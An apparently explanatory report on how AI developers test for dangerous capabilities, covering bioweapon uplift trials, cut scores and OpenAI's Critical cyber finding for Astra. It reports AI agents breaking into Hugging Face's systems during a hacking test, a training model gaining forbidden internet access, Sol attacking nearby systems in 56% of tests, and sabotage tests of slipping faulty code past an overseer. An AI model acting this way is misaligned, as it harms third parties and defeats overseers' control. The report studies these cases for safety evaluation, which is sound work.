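The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

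The models did seem to help people get started. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models succeeded, and that group grew cells successfully about six days earlier. People with models struggled to assemble DNA because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

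The novices in the computer-based trial got much more from their models. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Novices with and without models scored about the same only on a virology design task, where the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, so there was less for a model to find. The design was weaker than in the laboratory trial because the researchers randomly assigned only the participants who did the programming tasks. The other ten answered the written questions, alternating between having models and not having them.

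| Trial | What the researchers measured | Without a model | With a model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Marks for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | +38 points |
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | People who completed the work | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Correct answers | About 5% | Just over 17% | About 3.4 | About +12 points |

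All three trials measured "uplift" using models from around the middle of 2025, but the numbers in the table estimate different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the laboratory result with the computer-based one and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants, the time allowed and the difficulty of the tasks.

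Completed laboratory work is the closest match to the wording of most thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that "enables" novices to create a biological threat, which takes more than a plan or a correct answer. Every participant in Anthropic's trial, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical error. Anthropic's threshold is looser because it covers a model that "significantly helps" people make and deploy a weapon, and a much better plan could count as significant help. The Frontier Model Forum says a model crosses the threshold if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. Under that description, even the six days saved on growing cells are uplift of a kind, although the number of people who finished the core tasks did not rise.

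Amazon's threshold requires both expert-level instruction and "material uplift" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Gupta and colleagues report that plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but that they could confirm material uplift only for radiological weapons. They separately measured whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. A developer could report whichever of these results suited it as uplift, unless it had said in advance which one the threshold meant.

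Even completed laboratory work covers only part of what the thresholds describe. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project or deploy anything. The uplift for one task can also differ from the uplift for a whole project. If a model made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would make success at all five about 5.4 times as likely. Real steps are not independent, because the same skilled people tend to succeed at all of them. A step that the model doesn't help with may also stop nearly everyone. Measured uplift is an even less direct measure of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused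 outbreak.

### What a null result shows

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on their primary endpoint, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models. They had planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it was real. This assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

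The result rules out a very large effect under the trial's conditions. The 95% range for the ratio on the primary endpoint is 0.24 to 2.62. With a fivefold uplift, about 25 people with models would have finished, but only four did.

To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The range for the primary endpoint has the same upper end but describes something different.) They put the probability that the models help at all at 85.5%. This analysis was post hoc (not planned before the trial), so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that is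 not statistically significant. That is a fair summary, because the data are compatible both with models that hinder novices slightly and with models that double their chances.

Researchers who want to claim that a model is safe need a different kind of test. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an uplift would be tolerable and then check whether the data exclude anything larger. The upper end of 2.62 is just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but nobody had chosen that limit for this trial, and a limit on an attacker's overall uplift may not suit three separate laboratory tasks.

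The number of people a trial needs depends on how much uplift counts as "meaningful", which the thresholds don't specify. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, detecting a fivefold uplift with 95% power takes roughly 45 people in each group. Detecting a doubling with 90% power takes about 350. A developer that runs a trial with ten people per group has in effect decided that a moderate uplift doesn't matter, or at least accepted that the trial is unlikely to detect one.

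Gupta and colleagues call an uplift material if it is both statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so the same model could give material uplift in a trial with 400 people but not in a trial with 20. For the same reason, earlier null results are weak evidence that models give no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list a RAND study with 15 teams and a ratio of 0.94, and an OpenAI study with 100 participants and a ratio of 1.15. Neither ratio was statistically significant. The RAND study also used models from the summer of 2023.

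### Newer models and real attackers

By the time a trial is published, developers have usually released better models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since models are improving and novices are getting better at using them. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* described Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models as at an early stage. For Beam itself, Reflection ran only a small trial with written plans, in which novices with Beam scored lower than novices with Kimi K3, another AI model. Like Beam's ranking on the biology test, this comparison measures only what Beam adds to the models already available.

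Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests, which would be much faster, and keeping trials with people for occasional checks. But the prediction requires past data on both test scores and uplift, and there are still very few trials. The models in the laboratory trial were chosen for their high scores on biology tests, and they helped less than those scores suggested. A co-author of the trial writes in a METR post (2026) that the team ran it because they were uncertain what test scores mean for novices.

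Volunteers also differ from attackers in how hard they try. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, and did not allow them to study at home. Most people who answered the written questions in the computer-based trial had no financial reason to do well. A determined attacker might spend a year on the project and learn to get much more out of a model. But a determined person without a model would also get further than a volunteer, so it isn't clear whether stronger motivation would raise or lower the uplift. Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a model makes the difference between failure and success for five novices out of 100 and doesn't help the rest, the average uplift will be small, even though five successful attackers may be enough to cause serious harm.

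Ethics restricts the trials in ways that larger budgets cannot fix. Hong and colleagues chose harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody would learn to carry out a complete dangerous procedure. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the paper before approving it. Trials in which participants only write plans can cover the whole route to an attack, but better plans are more dangerous to publish. Anthropic keeps some of its limits and results secret for this reason. Its outside testers see the complete assessment, but other readers have to rely on the summary.

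## Setting the score that counts as reaching the threshold

Once a developer has its test tasks, it has to choose a cut score, which is the score that counts as reaching the threshold. Examiners make a similar choice when they decide how many questions a trainee doctor must answer correctly to qualify. Even their best methods for doing this leave a lot to judgement.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

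The best-known method is named after William Angoff, who published it in 1971 and credited Ledyard Tucker with the idea. Zieky and Perie describe the steps in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. A panel of perhaps 10 to 15 experts first agrees on a description of a *borderline candidate*, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every expert then estimates how many out of 100 borderline candidates would answer correctly. If one expert's estimates for a five-question test are 90, 80, 60, 40 and 30, that expert expects a borderline candidate to get 3 questions right (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3). The experts discuss their highest and lowest estimates and revise them, and the average of their totals becomes the provisional pass mark.

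In the *bookmark method*, which dates from the 1990s, the organisers use real candidates' results to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each expert reads through them and places a bookmark at the first one that a borderline candidate would have less than a set chance of answering correctly. The method's inventors set that chance at 67%, but some panels use 50%. A statistical model of the test then converts the bookmark's position into a score.

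In both methods, experts imagine how a borderline candidate would perform. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* notes that they may have very different people in mind. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes estimating such a person's chance of answering each question correctly as practically impossible. Zieky and Perie advise checking the estimates against real results, but they say that even a perfect panel could not find a "true" cut score, because none exists.

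Two panels can set different pass marks for the same test. Yousefi Afrashteh (2021), in *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods*, gave 32 questions on laboratory skills to 190 recent graduates in Tehran, and randomly assigned experts to an Angoff panel or a bookmark panel. The Angoff panel set the pass mark at 17.67, which 106 graduates reached, and the bookmark panel set it at 18.82, which 88 reached. The result for 18 people therefore depended on which panel's mark was used. The bookmark panel's mark agreed better with employers' ratings of the graduates' work. However, each method had only one panel, so the difference could have come from the people on the panels.

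AI developers have no equivalent of the employers' ratings. A panel would have to imagine a model that only just gives novices "meaningful help" and then estimate its score.

### Where AI developers get their numbers

Developers often use a human score as the cutoff. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting test results and illustrates it with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. In the example, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further testing. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they set such ranges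 before or after running the test, because a developer that knows the result could choose ranges to suit it.

A threshold set at a human score is easy to explain, but the low scores of working virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that a human score shows how well people do on the test, not the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

Expert judgement can connect the threshold score to the harm more directly. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want experts to agree on the dangerous level while designing the test, before any model has a score. One of their examples concerns a software developer at a power station or similar site who has no training in hacking. They suggest that a model becomes dangerous if it can write code that spreads through the site's network and would probably evade standard security software. They also recommend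 including tasks slightly below the dangerous level, so that testers can see when a model is approaching it.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the same security company under its new name, describes a method similar to the bookmark method. Testers group tasks by difficulty, plot the model's success rate at each level, and find the difficulty at which the rate drops to a cutoff they chose beforehand, such as 10%. Suppose a model's success rates at five levels are 100%, 90%, 55%, 15% and 3%. The rate drops to 50% soon after level 3 and to 10% between levels 4 and 5, so using the 10% cutoff instead of 50% raises the model's result by more than one level. A low cutoff makes sense if attackers can keep trying. With a 10% chance each time, 22 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

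A developer can also set the threshold score by working back from a risk estimate. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes how a team he worked with at Anthropic tried to set levels for combinations of skills such as hacking, planning and social engineering, but could not defend the levels. The team then turned to tests of sabotage, such as whether a model can slip faulty code past an overseer. It measured the results of single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that might take place in a year of use, and worked back from the simulated results to a threshold.

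As a simplified example, suppose serious harm requires the overseer to miss ten acts of sabotage in a row, and the developer accepts a 1% chance of that happening. The cut score is then about 63% success at a single act, because 0.63 to the tenth power is about 0.01. If five acts are enough to cause the harm, the cut score falls to about 40%. The developer still has to make judgements about the harm and how it would come about, but outsiders can discuss these more easily than a test score. Duvenaud's team also kept asking whether its tests measured the hard part of an attack.

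This method requires a developer to state how much risk it accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 10% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI specifies how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of severe harm it would accept.

### Indicative thresholds and deep dives

OpenAI tests capabilities in two layers. The first consists of automated tests, which the company can repeat often enough to keep up with its frequent releases. Each test has an "indicative threshold", OpenAI's term for a cut score, but the framework doesn't give figures for these scores. The second layer consists of "deep dives", slower investigations that check the automated results. They can include laboratory studies, assessments by outside testers, and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

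If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the model scores above them, the group can find that it has reached the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. The group is supposed to consider all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no score automatically decides the outcome, unlike under Florida's IQ rule.

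OpenAI also has to combine the results of several tests. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. Suppose each stage has one test and the tests' errors are independent. If each test catches 90% of dangerous models and OpenAI flags only models that cross the line on all five, it will catch 59% of the dangerous ones. If OpenAI instead flags any model that crosses the line on at least one test, and each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, it will flag 41% of the safe ones. Zieky and Perie suggest asking whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. It often can for an attacker, since someone who already has the materials doesn't need a model's help to acquire them.

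OpenAI's assessment of Astra in 2026 resembled the two layers. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first found it could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI then collected more evidence, ran more tests, and decided by 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The two layers may change, because OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August. It now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release.

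### How often luck decides the result

Even a well-chosen cut score will put some models on the wrong side by chance. Suppose a developer believes a model is dangerous if it would succeed at at least 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, so it sets the cut at 16 on a test of 20 such tasks. The 20 tasks are only a sample, so the percentage a model completes on the test can be higher or lower than the percentage it would complete if given every task of that kind.

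If the tasks are independent, the chance that a model with true rate *p* succeeds at exactly *k* of the 20 tasks is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20. For a model with a true rate of 70%, the chances of scoring 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 are 13.0%, 7.2%, 2.8%, 0.7% and 0.1%. This model is well below the danger level but still reaches the cut of 16 about 24% of the time. By the same formula, a model with a true rate of 85% misses the cut about 17% of the time.

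Moving the cut reduces one of these errors and increases the other:

| Cut score out of 20 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 70% reaches it | Chance that a model with a true rate of 85% misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 61% | 2% |
| 16 | 24% | 17% |
| 18 | 4% | 60% |

A longer test reduces both errors. With 80 tasks and the cut still at 80% (64 tasks), the first model reaches the cut about 3% of the time and the second misses it about 8% of the time. Irregular recommends running each test several times because models perform inconsistently, but rerunning the same 20 tasks doesn't show how a model would do on different ones.

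Models very close to the danger level remain hard to classify. A model with a true success rate of exactly 80% scores below the cut of 16 about 37% of the time. Zieky and Perie point out that if examiners set the pass mark at the score they expect from a borderline candidate, about half of borderline candidates will fail. That may be tolerable in a school exam, but a developer using the same method would miss about half of the models that are only just dangerous, so it has reason to set the cut lower.

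### The same result means something different as models improve

The probability that a flagged model is dangerous depends on both the test's error rates and the *prior*, the probability of danger that the developer would have given before seeing the result. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and the prior is 10%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 90 of the dangerous models and 270 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous (90 out of 360). It clears 10 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 1.6% chance.

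A few years later, models have improved so much that the prior is 50%. The test now flags 450 of 500 dangerous models and 150 of 500 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 75% chance of being dangerous. A model with a clear result has a 12.5% chance, eight times as high as before. The tasks, the cut score and the error rates have not changed, but a developer that still treats a clear result as reassuring is accepting far more risk than it used to.

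OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, which is 90% in both cases here. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it rises from 25% to 75% even though the test is the same. A developer therefore can't measure a test's precision once and rely on it for later models. Publishing the developer's prior along with the result would help.

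A flag is more informative when a deep dive confirms it. Suppose the deep dive confirms 90% of the flagged models that are dangerous and wrongly confirms 10% of those that are safe, and its errors are independent of the first test's. With a prior of 10%, it confirms 81 of the 90 flagged dangerous models and 27 of the 270 flagged safe ones, so a confirmed model has a 75% chance of being dangerous. But the two tests miss 19 of the 100 dangerous models, including 10 that never got a deep dive because the automated test cleared them. With a low indicative threshold, fewer dangerous models would miss the deep dive, and the false alarms would lead only to more testing.

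### Safety margins and saturation

A model can also become more capable after its release, as users find better instructions for it and connect it to better tools. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation, however thorough, as a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer can leave a safety margin for later gains by setting the cutoff score below the level at which it expects danger.

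Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true success rate reaches 85%, and better tools will add 10 percentage points in the year after its release. The developer then needs to catch a model with a true rate of 75% on release day. On the 20-task test, a cutoff of 16 successes misses this model more than half the time, while a cutoff of 12 catches it about 96% of the time. The lower cutoff also flags about 41% of models with a true rate of 55%, which would reach only 65% after a year.

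Nobody knows in advance how large the gains will be. AISI found no sign that models in its simulated attacks stop improving when they get more computation, so a margin based on last year's gains may be too small. The margin should probably be largest for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw a model if users find a way to make it more capable.

A test with a large safety margin becomes less useful sooner, because models reach its low cutoff score long before they are dangerous. Once every new model reaches the cutoff, the test is *saturated* and can no longer rule out danger. McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical test is informative mainly when a model scores below 60%. If all new models score 90%, every result calls for further testing, as the developer would have known without running the test. When a test flags every dangerous model and 95% of safe ones,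 a flag raises a 50% prior probability that a model is dangerous to only about 51%.

Some real tests already have this problem. On SecureBio's virology questions, every model that OpenAI compared in August 2025 scored above the human average, so a cutoff at that average would have counted all of them as reaching the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release in the areas it tracks because of the models' limitations. A saturated test can't support that argument, even if it is still true.

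The developer can replace a saturated test with a harder one, which takes time to build, or raise the cutoff score on the old test, which is much quicker. Raising the cutoff is reasonable if experts have learned that the danger begins at a higher score than they thought, but a developer whose model has just scored 14 also has an incentive to raise it from 12 to 16. Until a harder test is ready, models may be too capable for the old tests to show that they are safe, even if there is no evidence that they are dangerous. Anthropic has called this a "zone of ambiguity".

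### What false alarms cost

How low to set the score depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests restrict useful models and may lose people's trust, so that nobody listens when a real danger appears. Safeguards are also expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

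Zieky and Perie describe a rule for weighing the two errors. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, examiners should set the pass mark at the score where qualified people outnumber unqualified ones by two to one. By the same rule, a developer that thinks releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one should apply the safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the chance of danger before testing is 10%, the test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones then works well, because a flag raises that chance to 25% and a clear result lowers it to 1.6%, which is below the 5% cutoff.

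The same flag would not justify a long halt in development. If halting work on a safe model were as bad as continuing work on a dangerous one, a halt would be justified only when the chance of danger was above 50%, and the flag indicates only a 25% chance. The developer needs a separate, higher cutoff score for the halt, or much better evidence from an in-depth investigation. A university does something similar when it requires better English from foreign students of literature than from foreign students of mathematics.

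This rule also shows when a test is no longer useful for a decision. If the developer applies safeguards above a 1-in-21 chance of danger, this test can change the decision only while the prior is between about 2% and 26%. Below that range, the developer would release even a flagged model without safeguards, because it is still unlikely enough to be dangerous. Above it, the developer should apply safeguards even if the test clears the model, so the testing budget would be better spent on checking that the safeguards work.

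## Turning a test result into a deployment decision

When a model scores above the cutoff, people at the company still have to judge whether it has reached the threshold and whether their safeguards make it safe enough to release. They make both judgements knowing the downsides of each answer.

### Who decides and on what evidence

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the finding that a model has reached a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

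OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the equivalent decision.

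Because no score is final, the group can discount a high result if, for example, the test questions leaked into the training data. But outsiders cannot predict the finding from the scores or easily show that it was wrong, and two models with the same results could get different findings without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which helps, though it may summarise or redact what it publishes. Employees can also ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, which gives some people close to the model a chance to object.

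### Safeguards without a finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy such weapons. Anthropic did not find that Opus 4 had reached it, but the evidence included the trial with written plans, in which the model's uplift came close to Anthropic's limit.

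Under Anthropic's policy at the time, if the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with filters that block help with such weapons and with stronger protection against theft of the model file.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software for its user. The relevant threshold was High for biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices. The evidence came mostly from written tests and expert assessments, without a laboratory trial. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and launched it with the matching safeguards. It had already been preparing these safeguards, and later recalled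 that in June 2025 it had set out how it would strengthen its protections because its models were approaching the threshold.

OpenAI's framework did not oblige the company to do this. The framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but it does not have a general rule like Anthropic's for what to do when the evidence is unclear.

Precautionary treatment lets a developer apply safeguards without concluding that a model has reached the threshold. A 15% chance that the model is dangerous can be enough to justify safeguards, but a developer that announced that the model had reached the threshold would probably be wrong. The developer can accurately say that it cannot rule this out, and apply the safeguards on that basis.

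The disadvantage of applying safeguards as a precaution is that the developer may never learn whether they were needed. Once they are in place, it has little commercial reason to pay for a laboratory trial that would settle the question. People may also forget that the label was provisional. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" in cybersecurity. The company's best score on a set of capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026 it released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. By August 2026 it described a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" High. OpenAI may have had better evidence by then, but a reader who sees only the word "High" cannot tell whether the company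 established that the model had reached that level or assumed so as a precaution.

### A model held back without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later completed AISI's simulated network attack, but gave access only to a limited group of organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks to apply, so the company judged from the model's capabilities that general release was unwise.

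This was arguably the strictest of the four decisions in this section, and it did not rely on any threshold term. That is some evidence that the exact terms matter little if developers stop when they are worried. A company that acts without a threshold can also respond to a danger nobody wrote down in advance.

But a decision of this kind does not bind the company afterwards. Anthropic did not have to hold back its next model with the same abilities, and when it widened access, outsiders had no stated condition to check that decision against. If a rival had released a similar model the following week, the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing its own.

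### GPT-6 Astra and the word "many"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. It made the finding on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one whose makers have taken extra care to protect it from attack.

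In its September announcement, OpenAI described three sets of results. The first came from ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. Astra scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below Critical, scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Astra's score is weak evidence about whether it meets the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. The test is also saturated, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training.

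OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's training data stops at the end of April, so it is much less likely to have seen them in training. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and used less computation. But these flaws were also already known, and all 20 were in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, an unplanned result that is more telling.

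The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from experts who tested Astra on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

One browser and one operating system may not count as "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework does not specify whether "many systems" means many different products or many installations. If it means products, OpenAI was generalising from two. A model that could defeat only 30% of hardened products would have a 9% chance of defeating two chosen at random, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement how the experts chose these two or whether they tried others. If it means installations, two products may be enough, because hospitals, banks and power companies run the same few browsers and operating systems.

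OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also slightly looser than the threshold itself. OpenAI writes that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This would still be true if a person guided some of the steps, whereas the threshold rules out human intervention. The summary also leaves out "critical" and "all severity levels". OpenAI does not specify in the announcement how much the experts helped during their assessments, or which of the two conditions Astra met. The model's system card includes a preparedness assessment, so the announcement may not contain all of OpenAI's evidence.

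The published results fall somewhat short of a strict reading of the threshold's wording. OpenAI's finding was therefore cautious, since a company wanting to avoid this finding could have pointed to the word "many" and asked for a year of further tests. It also seems right to measure the results against the potential harm, because an attacker with working exploits for a major browser and a major operating system can already reach a very large number of computers.

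### What Critical has required since 2023

OpenAI's 2023 framework set the Critical threshold at a model that could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which no test could establish because nobody can try all software. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought at the time that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, because a mistake at that level could be irreversible. In 2025, OpenAI changed "all software projects" to "many" hardened systems, which made the threshold easier to reach and test. OpenAI's list of that year's main changes does not mention this edit, and the description of the harm beside the threshold still refers to exploits "for all software".

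The published results for Astra quite closely match the 2023 definition of High, which covered models able to develop high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, possibly with new techniques. So a model that OpenAI calls Critical in 2026 would probably have been rated High in 2023.

The consequences changed too:

| | Before further development of a Critical model | Before release of a Critical model |
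|---|---|---|
| 2023 text | Safeguards must bring the risk down to High or lower | Safeguards must bring the risk down to Medium or lower |
| 2025 text | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard; risk during development must be "sufficiently" minimised | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and held back other work until it met stricter controls | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and limited access to advanced cyber abilities |

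Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have measured the remaining risk by rerunning the same tests on the model with its safeguards on. In 2025 the company called this approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. It was probably right to do so, because a model that refuses every question will fail the test while revealing little about what happens when someone gets past the refusals. But the change removed a fixed standard. The 2023 text defined "medium", which for cybersecurity was roughly a model that makes skilled attackers more than twice as fast, while the 2025 text does not define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

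Taken literally, the word "specified" in the 2025 text means the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be, even if it has not built them. A separate rule requires effective safeguards during development, so OpenAI could not continue just by listing them. But the framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, and when OpenAI published it, nobody had defined a Critical standard.

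OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. This was a forecast, but readers could expect from it that fuller rules would exist by the time OpenAI faced the deployment decision. Instead, OpenAI assessed, classified and released Astra under the 2025 text.

### The pauses

The 2023 framework contains a hypothetical case much like Astra's. In it, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training it until safeguards are ready, and an outside auditor confirms that they work. With Astra, in 2026, the warning came later, from tests of a model that already existed, and the pauses had more than one cause.

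In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Constantin (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

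OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Many other tasks involving Astra also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

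It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. When OpenAI first announced its doubts about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The August post attributes the slower pace to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The September announcement describes the two-week pause as a response to the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was a Critical risk, when the company had said only that it might be. Precautionary treatment is easily mistaken for such a determination, and the mistake makes the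 pause look more like a result of the framework than the evidence supports.

If the duty to halt began only with the formal finding, it never took effect, because OpenAI had safeguards to present on the day it made the finding. The clause arguably worked as intended, since its purpose is to make a company prepare safeguards before it goes further. Its weakness is that the company chooses when to make the finding, so it can wait until it is ready. OpenAI reduced this problem in Astra's case by pausing the activities that did not meet its new security requirements as soon as it could not rule out Critical.

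IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a statement OpenAI made in November, says that the company later stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after 20 September. A model in training had gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. This pause had nothing to do with a threshold. OpenAI's clearest halts in 2026 thus followed its models' actual behavior rather than the capabilities that its thresholds cover.

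### Why OpenAI judged the risk low enough

OpenAI said its safeguards had to address both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably, added systems that detect harmful requests, and set stricter limits for accounts that seem risky. In tests that included attempts to bypass the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The general version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but refuses more advanced requests. OpenAI first gave the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

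OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving the models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to attack nearby systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use it with tools, and can stop a task automatically. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

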